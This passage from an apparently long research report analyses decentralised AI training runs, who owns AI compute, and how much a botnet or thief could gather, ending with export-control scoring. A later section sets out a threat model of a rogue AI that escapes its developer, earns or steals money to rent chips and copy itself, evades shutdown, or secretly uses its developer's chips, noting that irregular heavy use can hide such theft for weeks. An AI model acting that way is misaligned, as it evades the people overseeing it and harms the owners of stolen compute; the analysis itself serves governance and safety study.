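The loss grows with the number of nodes, because each copy learns from different text and drifts away from the others. Epoch AI concludes from later experiments that going from one node to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for n nodes is

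1.5^(log n / log 8)

For 10,000 nodes this gives a factor of 6, so the run would need six times as many operations as a run in a data centre to produce an equally good model. The estimate extrapolates from results with eight nodes to more than a thousand times as many, so it could be badly wrong in either direction. The penalty depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of chips, so ten data centres with 100,000 GPUs each would have a far smaller penalty than 10,000 small nodes.

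### Sending smaller updates

Nodes can also shrink each update. They can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with both kinds of compression, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes

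64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072

This is 146 times smaller. The node records whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so a small change repeated many times is eventually sent.

Compressing updates 146-fold and exchanging them every 30 steps would cut the 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3 to about 14 months if each node downloaded no more than it uploaded. But in SparseLoCo, every node downloads the compressed updates of all the others, so the traffic grows with the size of the group.

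Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights. Compression reduces each node's update from 288 GB to about 2 GB, but in a group of 20 nodes, each has to download the other 19 updates, or about 37 GB. They report that an exchange took 70 seconds, with each node's downloads limited to 500 Mbps. At that speed, downloading 37 GB would take about ten minutes. The reported time fits much better if the limit applied to each of a node's eight GPUs separately, or 4,000 Mbps per node. If so, the run needed connections far faster than most homes have.

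Compression also makes the updates less accurate. The damage looks modest so far, but researchers have tested few of these combinations on large models.

### Exchanging updates during training

The nodes that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of exchanging updates, so their GPUs were idle about 18% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this waiting by having the nodes exchange one part of the weights at a time and keep training while the data travels. Together with less frequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, this reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

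The disadvantage is that the averages are out of date when they arrive. Suppose a node sends a weight of 0.80, and the average across all nodes is 0.85. By the time the average arrives, the node has trained its weight down to 0.78. Overwriting this with 0.85 would erase the training done in the meantime. Avraham and colleagues instead have the node add 0.05, the difference between the average and the value it sent, which gives 0.83. In their system, an exchange could last as long as five training steps.

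### Splitting the model by layers

All of these methods require every node to hold a full copy of the model. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that this excludes nearly everyone, because each node in the Covenant run needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which together rent for about $50 an hour. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which develops a rival system.

The alternative is pipeline parallelism, where each machine holds only a few consecutive layers, as in the chain of home computers that runs DeepSeek-R1. This lets a gaming card help train a model far too large to fit in its memory. But the machines have to pass intermediate results forward and corrections backward for every piece of text, so they can't save bandwidth by exchanging data only once every few hundred steps.

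In the 8.6-billion-weight model that Avraham and colleagues trained, each token's intermediate result is a list of 5,120 numbers. A passage of 4,096 tokens therefore requires

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

at every boundary between machines. At 200 Mbps this takes more than three seconds in each direction.

This is less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the length of the list doubles the data sent, but it quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, because the weight matrices double in both height and width. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) gives this as one reason decentralised training may be further along than many researchers realise.

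Pluralis, the company that developed the 8.6-billion-weight model, also compresses the intermediate results 100-fold. It restricts the layers so that every list of 5,120 numbers is the sum of a part both machines already know and a combination of about 51 fixed patterns. A machine sends only the amount of each pattern, and the next machine rebuilds the full list exactly. This cuts the transfer time from more than three seconds to about 0.03 seconds.

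No data is lost in transit, but the model is more restricted. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion weights instead of 8.6 billion. The restriction didn't slow learning in the developers' tests, but those tests used models with only about a billion weights.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes a more radical change, in which each block of layers trains on its own task and needs no corrections from later blocks. On a small text dataset, a model trained this way had a prediction error of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained in the usual way. The method depends heavily on updates arriving in time. In a simulation on one GPU, the error barely changed when 86% of the updates met the deadline, but rose from 1.91 to 2.29 when only 22% did. Nobody has shown that the method works for a large model.

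### Letting remote machines only write text

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning, works better over slow connections than the main training does. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the GPU time, and the machines doing it don't have to communicate with each other. Remote machines can therefore write the answers while a smaller group of well-connected machines updates the weights.

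Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from the open model QwQ-32B and using more than 800 nodes. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that did the training.

Remote machines generate answers with an old version of the model, often two to five updates behind, and the trainers have to redo some of the calculation with the current weights. Each remote machine or group also has to hold the whole model and keep downloading new versions. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model is 64 GB, which takes more than two hours to download at 60 Mbps.

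It's also unclear how much INTELLECT-2 improved on the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which it did slightly worse, and they don't know whether the decentralised training or wider problems with reinforcement learning caused this. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for the successor model, INTELLECT-3.

### What the actual runs achieved

This table lists runs that trained a model from scratch. The compute figures are calculated as six operations per weight per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured its compute.

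| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly home computers** | | | | | |
| Pluralis's first public run | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | More than 1,700 consumer GPUs | – |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed nodes, plus the company's own | 3.1×10²² |
| **Scattered data-centre GPUs** | | | | | |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6×10²² |
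| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 nodes at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8×10²³ |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 6.6×10²⁰ |

Pluralis's 2025 run shows that home computers are difficult to train on. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports connections as slow as 80 Mbps and GPUs that differed in speed by a factor of about five. Some nodes averaged their updates with only 10% of the others in their group. At first, the software gave new nodes work immediately to measure their speed. This slowed the whole network when many slow nodes joined and left, so the developers moved new nodes to the back of the queue.

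Pluralis-8B did much better, learning almost as well as a model trained in a data centre even though nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised system of H100s.

The network was small, though. It averaged about 9×10¹⁵ FLOP/s (3.1×10²² FLOP over 40 days), which 23 H100s, or about three servers, could match at 40% utilisation. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes the run as using thousands of GPUs, but the developers count 330 contributed nodes over the whole period.

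Pluralis-8B also relied on its operator, and volunteers alone have not yet trained a model of this size. After the opening phase, Pluralis ran all 24 nodes for the first and last parts of the model, and four nodes for each of the five parts in between. The company also ran the service that decided who could join and which layers they would train.

Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs by compute, was open to anyone who had the hardware. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and an average of 17 nodes took part in each exchange. A blockchain-based system tested participants' updates and paid for useful ones, so that new participants would replace those who left.

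The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, including WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where it scored 75.9% against 80.4%. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of decentralised training, but they suggest that it didn't seriously harm performance. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so a model comparable to it in 2026 is still far behind the best models.

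Other runs went less well. Consilience 40B, from the start-up Nous Research, had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens when Lidin and colleagues tested it. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%, and did worse than the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests.

### Why the largest model isn't the largest run

Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it used about 700 times less compute. Macrocosmos stopped the training after two days because of the cost. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did. The run shows that the pipeline method can handle a model of this size at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre, but it gives almost no evidence of how good the finished model would be.

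Cruz argues that the method could both make training possible and lower its cost. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion-100B cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant node. But based on the reported speeds, each Orion copy did about 1.8×10¹⁵ useful operations per second while it was training, compared with about 4×10¹⁵ for each Covenant node, so the two did about the same amount of work per dollar. The pipeline makes it much cheaper for one person to join, since a single A100 costs $1.25 an hour, but it doesn't yet make the training itself cheaper.

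0G Labs (2026) also claims the record for size, with a 107-billion-weight model that it says it trained in July 2025 over 1,000 Mbps connections. The company made the claim in a press release and based it on the number of weights, not the amount of training. In the same release, it said it would train the model again in public and publish the results.

### When one company owns all the sites

Large companies have a much easier version of this problem. Google DeepMind (2026) used a newer version of DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links that carried 2,000 to 5,000 Mbps. In the company's tests, the method matched the quality of conventional training.

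A company can also avoid most of the loss from infrequent exchanges by building a faster network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites that use 10 gigawatts in total. The sites exchange complete updates for a model with 72 trillion weights in under a quarter of a second. This requires 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre carrying 6 million billion bits per second, which is 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek example.

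The network would cost an estimated $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. So distance isn't much of an obstacle for a hyperscaler, which, unlike volunteers, can pay for fibre and put tens of thousands of identical chips at each end.

### How far behind are these networks, and are they catching up?

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It estimated that Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. Covenant-72B, which finished later, still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, and Pluralis-8B used about 16,000 times less. The gap is probably wider now, because the largest training runs have grown since Grok 4.

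Epoch AI also estimated the speed of Covenant's network at 9×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading AI data centre. But the timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply a much lower speed. In each round, 20 nodes processed about 236 million tokens in a little over 21 minutes, which works out at about 8×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined 8-bit peak of all the participating GPUs, so it may not reflect achieved performance. Using the lower figure, the data centre is nearly 4,000 times as fast as the network.

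The compute used in decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest training runs overall grew about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, if both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, or around mid-2031.

Much of that growth came from a very low starting point, and growing 20-fold from there is easier than from a network of B200s. In one early project, volunteers took 22 days to do work that would have taken eight V100 GPUs a little over three months.

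The more recent runs have grown more slowly. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. That is no faster than the frontier, so at this rate decentralised training would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a single well-funded project could change the growth rate. But if the 20-fold trend had held, a run would have reached several times 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026, and none of the runs here is close to that.

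### Could they reach the frontier?

Epoch AI is optimistic about the technology. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large with stronger compression. Developers usually increase the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model, so this would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training could allow another doubling in size and a further fourfold increase in compute. The result would be

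6×10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP

That is only about 3% of Grok 4's total, so going further would take faster connections or methods that nobody has tested at scale. Covenant-72B supports the first part of the estimate, since it is about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. But it trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute.

Epoch AI is more doubtful that these projects can gather enough computers. It estimates that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with the volunteer project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. It still considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

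Developers expect much more. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) of Pluralis argues that a network that pays its contributors could assemble far more computing power than any company. Long thinks its lower efficiency would then be tolerable, because users will pay for the best model and the cost of training it matters less. Gensyn's *GPT@home* also claims that decentralised networks can gather several orders of magnitude more compute than the largest planned cloud clusters. When someone predicted that Macrocosmos's system would reach a trillion weights between late 2026 and mid-2027, the company's chief executive replied "too slow", according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*.

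These developers have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and the record so far doesn't support their timetables. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, published three months after that deadline, was roughly as good as Llama 2.

The optimistic case also looks difficult because of the number of machines it needs. To match Grok 4's compute in 100 days, a network would have to do about 5.8×10¹⁹ useful operations per second, about 720 times as many as Covenant's did. That would take about 14,000 nodes with eight B200s each, or 115,000 GPUs. If the DiLoCo penalty is about sixfold at that scale, the network would need about six times as many operations to get an equally good model. The present way of exchanging updates would also become unworkable, because each node would have to download about 28 terabytes each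 round.

The pipeline method avoids some of this by letting many small machines share one copy of the model, so there would be fewer copies to keep in sync. It seems to be the better method for home computers. But the largest such run did the work of about 23 H100s, and its developers would have to persuade people to contribute thousands of times as much hardware to train a large model.

Better methods may not close the gap either. Kryś and colleagues point out that hyperscalers can adopt any technique that makes decentralised training more efficient, and that they have far more chips to use it on.

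## How much computing power could a thief, a botnet or a rogue AI gather?

A botnet of a million hijacked home computers could do roughly as much AI arithmetic as 1,100 H100s. Several inputs to this estimate are guesses, but even a very generous estimate is less than a thousandth of the AI computing power that chip companies have sold. A thief with money or a stolen account could match the botnet's computing power more easily, and could do more with it because fast links connect the chips in a data centre.

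### Who owns the AI chips

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, fewer were running by then, about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six.

All the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that this total grew 2.6-fold over the following year. That implies about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. The figure could be off by several million, because the high end of most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales is about twice the low end, and its totals include retired chips.

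Tom's Hardware's worldwide total of "more than 15 million" is probably an older count, because Epoch AI gave 15.7 million in December 2025. If so, the two largest AI sites hold about a fifteenth of the world's AI computing power rather than a seventh.

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Applied to 20 million H100-equivalents, that share gives this breakdown:

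| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million |
| Meta | About 2.3 million |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 6.9 million |
| Everyone else | About 5.8 million |

"Everyone else" includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies, and Elon Musk's xAI, whose two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. It also includes many unidentified owners, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only as "Other". Its estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips.

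The 5.8 million H100-equivalents that the largest companies don't own would, in principle, fill 725,000 servers with eight H100s each. One such server can run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, so a thief would need only a tiny fraction of these chips to run a few copies of a stolen model.

A thief or rogue AI could also get access to the hyperscalers' own chips, because four of the five rent computers to other companies. The fifth, Meta, has no cloud division. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, though that share includes computing for customers who use Google's own models.

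Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Many chips are also idle at any given moment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI work needs at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any one time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. A colleague of the writer counted chips instead of workloads and got 2.7 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% comes from conversations, and a plausible range of 10% to 30% would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The idle 80% also includes chips in transit or not yet fully online, which a hijacker couldn't use.

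### A million hijacked home computers

A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' permission. None of the figures above include home computers, so estimating a botnet's computing power takes a separate calculation:

usable FLOP/s = machines × share with a usable GPU × share of time available × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation

The best evidence for some of these inputs comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers let their computers simulate proteins. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports about 280,000 GPUs among just over a million devices at the project's peak, or about 28 GPUs per 100 devices. Volunteers who donate computing power are probably more likely than most people to own a good graphics card, so 28% is the high case here and 20% is the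 middle one.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share with a usable GPU | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Share of time available | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Peak speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | 3.6 | 30 | 210 |
| Utilisation | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Usable speed (FLOP/s) | 1.8×10¹⁵ | 4.5×10¹⁷ | 8.8×10¹⁸ |
| H100s needed for the same work at 40% utilisation | 5 | 1,100 | 22,000 |

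The low speed per GPU is Folding@home's estimated total divided by its number of GPUs. This is the speed of a very old card, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed that every device was slower than a card released before 2015. The high speed is an RTX 5090's. The 25% utilisation comes from Pluralis-8B, the model trained mostly on home computers, which was 63% as efficient as a centralised system (63% of 40% is about 25%). The low utilisation of 5% comes from training the French model Lucie on H100s in a supercomputer.

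The other inputs, including the time available and the middle speed of 30 trillion FLOP/s, are assumptions. The low and high cases differ by a factor of nearly 5,000 because each combines several extreme values. A botnet's GPUs won't all be twelve years old, and they certainly won't all be RTX 5090s. The equivalent of a few hundred to a few thousand H100s seems more realistic.

At the middle rate, a botnet would need about 260 million computers to match the 300,000 H100-equivalents of xAI's first Colossus site.

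### What the botnet could run

Arithmetic capacity equal to 1,100 H100s is less useful when it is spread over a million homes. In the middle case, about 60,000 GPUs are available at any moment. If each has 24 GB of memory, which is a generous assumption, DeepSeek-R1 needs at least 14 of them, so the botnet could run about 4,300 copies. Internet delays would limit each copy to 1.4 tokens per second, so the whole botnet would produce about 6,000 tokens per second. One server with eight H100s can produce up to 20,000 tokens per second when it serves 256 users at once.

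The botnet could raise its total output by handling several requests at once on each chain of cards, if the cards had enough memory. Small models would suit it much better, because each of the 60,000 GPUs could run its own copy without exchanging data with other homes.

The botnet looks far less promising for training. At 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would do about 3.9×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, eight times the computation used to train Covenant-72B but less than 1% of that used to train Grok 4. The training software would have to handle about 50 times the computing power used for Pluralis-8B, on machines whose owners hadn't agreed to take part and might remove the software at any time.

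### Comparing the estimate with Folding@home

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months in 2020, when it turned to studying the coronavirus. Zimmerman and colleagues estimate its peak speed at 1.01×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, five times the peak of Summit, the fastest supercomputer at the time. Epoch AI gives a higher peak of 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Both figures are estimates. Volunteers could turn their machines on and off at any time, and the machines contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of each job. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore counted the devices that took part within three days and assumed a speed for each. The project's website used a longer period, which may explain why its figure is higher.

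The botnet's middle case of 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s is between a fifth and a half of Folding@home's peak, for about the same number of machines. That seems reasonable because, although today's cards are faster, Folding@home's volunteers leave their computers running for the project on purpose, and neural networks are harder than protein simulations to spread over many machines.

Folding@home's researchers divided their work into small simulations that ran independently. A home computer could work on one for tens of minutes to a few days before sending anything back. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home could do about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. But this assumes that the network could train a model as efficiently as it simulated proteins, and nobody has shown that it could.

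### What Bitcoin shows about money

People will also contribute hardware if paid, and Bitcoin is the largest example. Bitcoin miners compete to calculate hashes, short codes that a fixed formula produces from a block of data. Epoch AI estimates that their equipment is worth about $30 billion, using figures from the mining company IREN.

IREN puts the cost of calculating a billion billion hashes per second at about $30 million. Chips account for $18.9 million of that. They draw 15 megawatts, and the buildings and power supply cost $750,000 per megawatt, or about $11 million. The whole network was about 943 times as fast, so at IREN's prices it would cost

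943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

None of those chips can run a neural network, because they are built only for hashing and can't multiply matrices. A thief who took over the entire Bitcoin network would gain no AI computing power. The buildings and power connections would be more useful, but only to someone who could buy AI chips to put in them.

The comparison with Bitcoin is still relevant to projects that pay people to contribute GPUs, because it shows that payments can attract tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment without any company in charge. According to Epoch AI, the same $30 billion would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, large enough to train a frontier model. But people bought Bitcoin equipment because mining could be profitable, and a network that trains AI models would need a similarly reliable source of income. A botnet gives owners no such incentive to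 add equipment, because its operator pays them nothing.

### Renting and buying chips

Eight B200 GPUs rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz. Each B200 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so one H100-equivalent rents for about $2.70 an hour, or $24,000 a year. At that rate, renting the computing power of the middle-case botnet would cost about $26 million a year.

A criminal group with that much to spend would have little reason to build a botnet for AI work, because it could rent chips in a few buildings with fast connections and run large models at full speed. A group that already controls a million computers might still use them, because the extra computing costs it almost nothing.

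Larger customers sometimes pay more. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the price would be $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about twice the rate for the B200s. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Demand for computing power has been so strong that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

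The shortage affects a small buyer much less. Anyone who wants 100,000 GPUs has to negotiate with one of a few very large companies, and a deal of that size is hard to keep secret. A single eight-GPU server is an ordinary purchase, costing about $320,000 at the $40,000 per H100 that Dean assumes.

Illegal buyers have obtained far more than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares two sets of trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it isn't proof, because trade records can disagree for other reasons.

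If the whole $3.2 billion difference was AI hardware, it would equal about 80,000 H100s at $40,000 each. That is over 70 times the computing power of the middle-case botnet, and about 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. But smuggling on this scale requires billions of dollars, companies willing to handle the goods and data centres to put them in, so it is better evidence of what organised businesses can do than of what a lone thief or an escaped AI system could.

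### Stolen accounts

Stealing computing time costs much less than buying it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, disclosed that in March 2026 an intruder gained access to one of its accounts with an AI company and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks.

At $2.70 per H100-hour, $600,000 would rent about 440 H100s for the three weeks. The AI company probably used fewer chips, because its prices have to cover more than hardware. One stolen account may still have supplied a substantial fraction of the computing power that a million hijacked home computers could supply.

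METR was slow to notice partly because it often uses models very heavily. The AI company had also given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on the account. Most paying customers would probably have noticed a $600,000 charge, though not necessarily within three weeks. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. In May 2026, another group of attackers probed METR's systems but didn't get any private data. They were apparently motivated by money and may have been looking for access to frontier models.

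The intruder in March got output from models that the public could already use. That access can be used for fraud or resold, but it can't be used to run stolen weights, because the AI company decides which models run on its chips. The company can also see how customers use its models and close an account. To run a stolen model, a thief would need an account that rents the chips themselves. The chips' owner could still end the theft by switching off access, so the thief would have to keep finding new accounts. Stolen computing time therefore suits short projects better than an AI system that needs to run for years.

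### Could a rogue AI keep growing?

A rogue AI here means an AI system that runs without anyone's permission on hardware its developer doesn't control. In November 2024, METR published an analysis of how such systems might spread by earning or stealing money, using it to pay for computing power, and running more copies of themselves to get more money. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents spreading widely, but disagreed about how many there were likely to be.

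The low cost of running one more copy helps explain why they found no such barrier. Eight H100s cost about $22 an hour at the rate above. If those chips run 256 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each copy costs less than 9 cents an hour. An agent that earned a dollar an hour could pay for itself and ten others. Agents with long contexts would cost more, and an agent that used all eight chips by itself would have to earn the full $22 an hour.

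The main counterargument is that lawful owners have far more chips and would outcompete the rogue agents. If an AI agent can do a job for 9 cents an hour, a legitimate company can offer the same service, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of computing. The rogue agents would probably have higher costs, because they would have to hide and sometimes lose their hardware. They might then earn too little from legal work to grow.

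Rogue agents could earn more from crime than from legal work, since they wouldn't be competing with legitimate companies. But they would be competing with human criminals, who can use free models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. If the rogue agents ran a stolen frontier model, they would lose most of their advantage over other hackers within about half a year, unless they could improve the model. Improving it through large-scale training would take much more computing power than running it.

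Lawful owners are also adding chips quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is about 22,000 H100-equivalents a day, so each day's shipments matched the high estimate for the entire million-machine botnet. To hold 1% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, rogue agents would have needed about 310,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $7.4 billion a year. If the total grows 2.6-fold again over the following year, they would then need about 800,000 to keep the same share.

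By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak AI computing power but about 73% of its estimated capacity for running agents with very long contexts. Rogue agents that had to use older GPUs or gaming cards would therefore have an even smaller share of this capacity than of the world's H100-equivalents.

This is a strong argument against a rogue AI being able to pay for a large share of the world's computing power, but it gives much less reassurance about the harm that a small population of agents could do. If rogue agents made $100 million a year and spent all of it on renting chips, they could afford about 4,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.014% of the total. At 256 copies per eight-GPU server, that would be enough to run more than 130,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. With longer contexts there might be only a few thousand copies, which is still a lot for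 a criminal organisation.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on which threat people fear. A rogue AI would have to beat companies with millions of chips to dominate the economy, but one that only committed fraud or attacked computer systems would need to earn enough to cover its costs and replace hardware faster than the authorities shut it down. It is uncertain how quickly the authorities could do that, and their speed matters more in the second case than the number of chips Google owns.

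### Staying inside the developer's data centre

An AI system might not have to leave its developer's data centre to get more computing power. If it could use its developer's chips without permission, even a small share would be more than most outside sources could offer. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how much the largest developers were using, with 1% of each added for comparison:

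| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | 1% of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 16,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 10,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 6,000 |

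One percent of OpenAI's computing power equalled that of about 15 middle-case botnets. A developer's chips are also already set up to run its models, so the AI system wouldn't need to adapt to unfamiliar hardware or split itself between distant machines.

It would have to escape the notice of people who control the power supply and can inspect everything the chips do. Computing power is also expensive and scarce, so developers have good reason to track it. But METR's experience suggests that heavy, irregular use can hide a theft for weeks, and the largest AI developers use far more computing power than METR does.

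## What does the gap mean for rules that track or limit computing power?

Rules on computing power work best against projects that need thousands of AI accelerators in a few data centres. They can make it harder to train a frontier model in secret, but they can do little about someone who runs a stolen model on a desktop computer.

### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through computing power because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few suppliers make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

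Large AI sites can be detected because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images reveal most large data centres, although an owner could hide one underground. The images don't show what the chips are being used for, so regulators also need information from the owner.

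Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. Sastry and colleagues note that owners can easily expel hackers once they detect them, but the intruder who used METR's account had access for three weeks first. Computing power is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds.

The supply chain is very concentrated. In 2020, TSMC produced about 90% of the most advanced chips made for outside customers. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

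All four properties become much less useful when the work fits on ordinary hardware. Nobody could detect a Mac Studio running DeepSeek-R1 by its power use. The thief owns the machine, so no cloud company can cut off access. Adding up the speeds of the world's home computers wouldn't reveal which ones were running stolen models, and restricting sales of every fast laptop would disrupt a huge consumer market.

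Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they don't expect consumer devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models or serving them to many users. The botnet estimate supports both points, but it doesn't rule out a single thief running one copy of a model.

### How export controls score a chip

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) identifies these chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

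TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so the first two terms together equal the peak speed on a datasheet. Here is the calculation for an H100:

| Precision | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16 bits | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The highest value counts, so the H100 scores 15,832. The 2023 threshold for a licence was 4,800. Halving the precision doubles the H100's peak speed but leaves its score almost unchanged, so a chip maker can't change the score much by quoting a different precision. By this method, El Capitan would score about twice as high as Google's Ironwood pod, instead of 24 times lower.

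The method works only if speed doubles when precision halves. But OpenAI's Jalapeño runs almost four times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score rises from about 27,000 to 53,600.

Some chips that scored below 4,800 also needed a licence if they packed a lot of performance into a small area. For example, a data-centre chip that scores 2,000 with 300 square millimetres of advanced silicon has 6.7 points per square millimetre and needs a licence. A data-centre chip with the same score and 800 square millimetres has 2.5 and doesn't need one. This density test probably stops companies from avoiding the rule by dividing a large chip into several small ones. Chips for consumer devices were exempt if they scored less than 4,800.

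The 2023 score ignores memory bandwidth. A chip with an H100's memory but a seventh of its arithmetic speed would score about 2,260. It would need no licence under these thresholds if its silicon covered more than about 710 square millimetres. Yet it could generate text for a single user as fast as an H100, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of that task.

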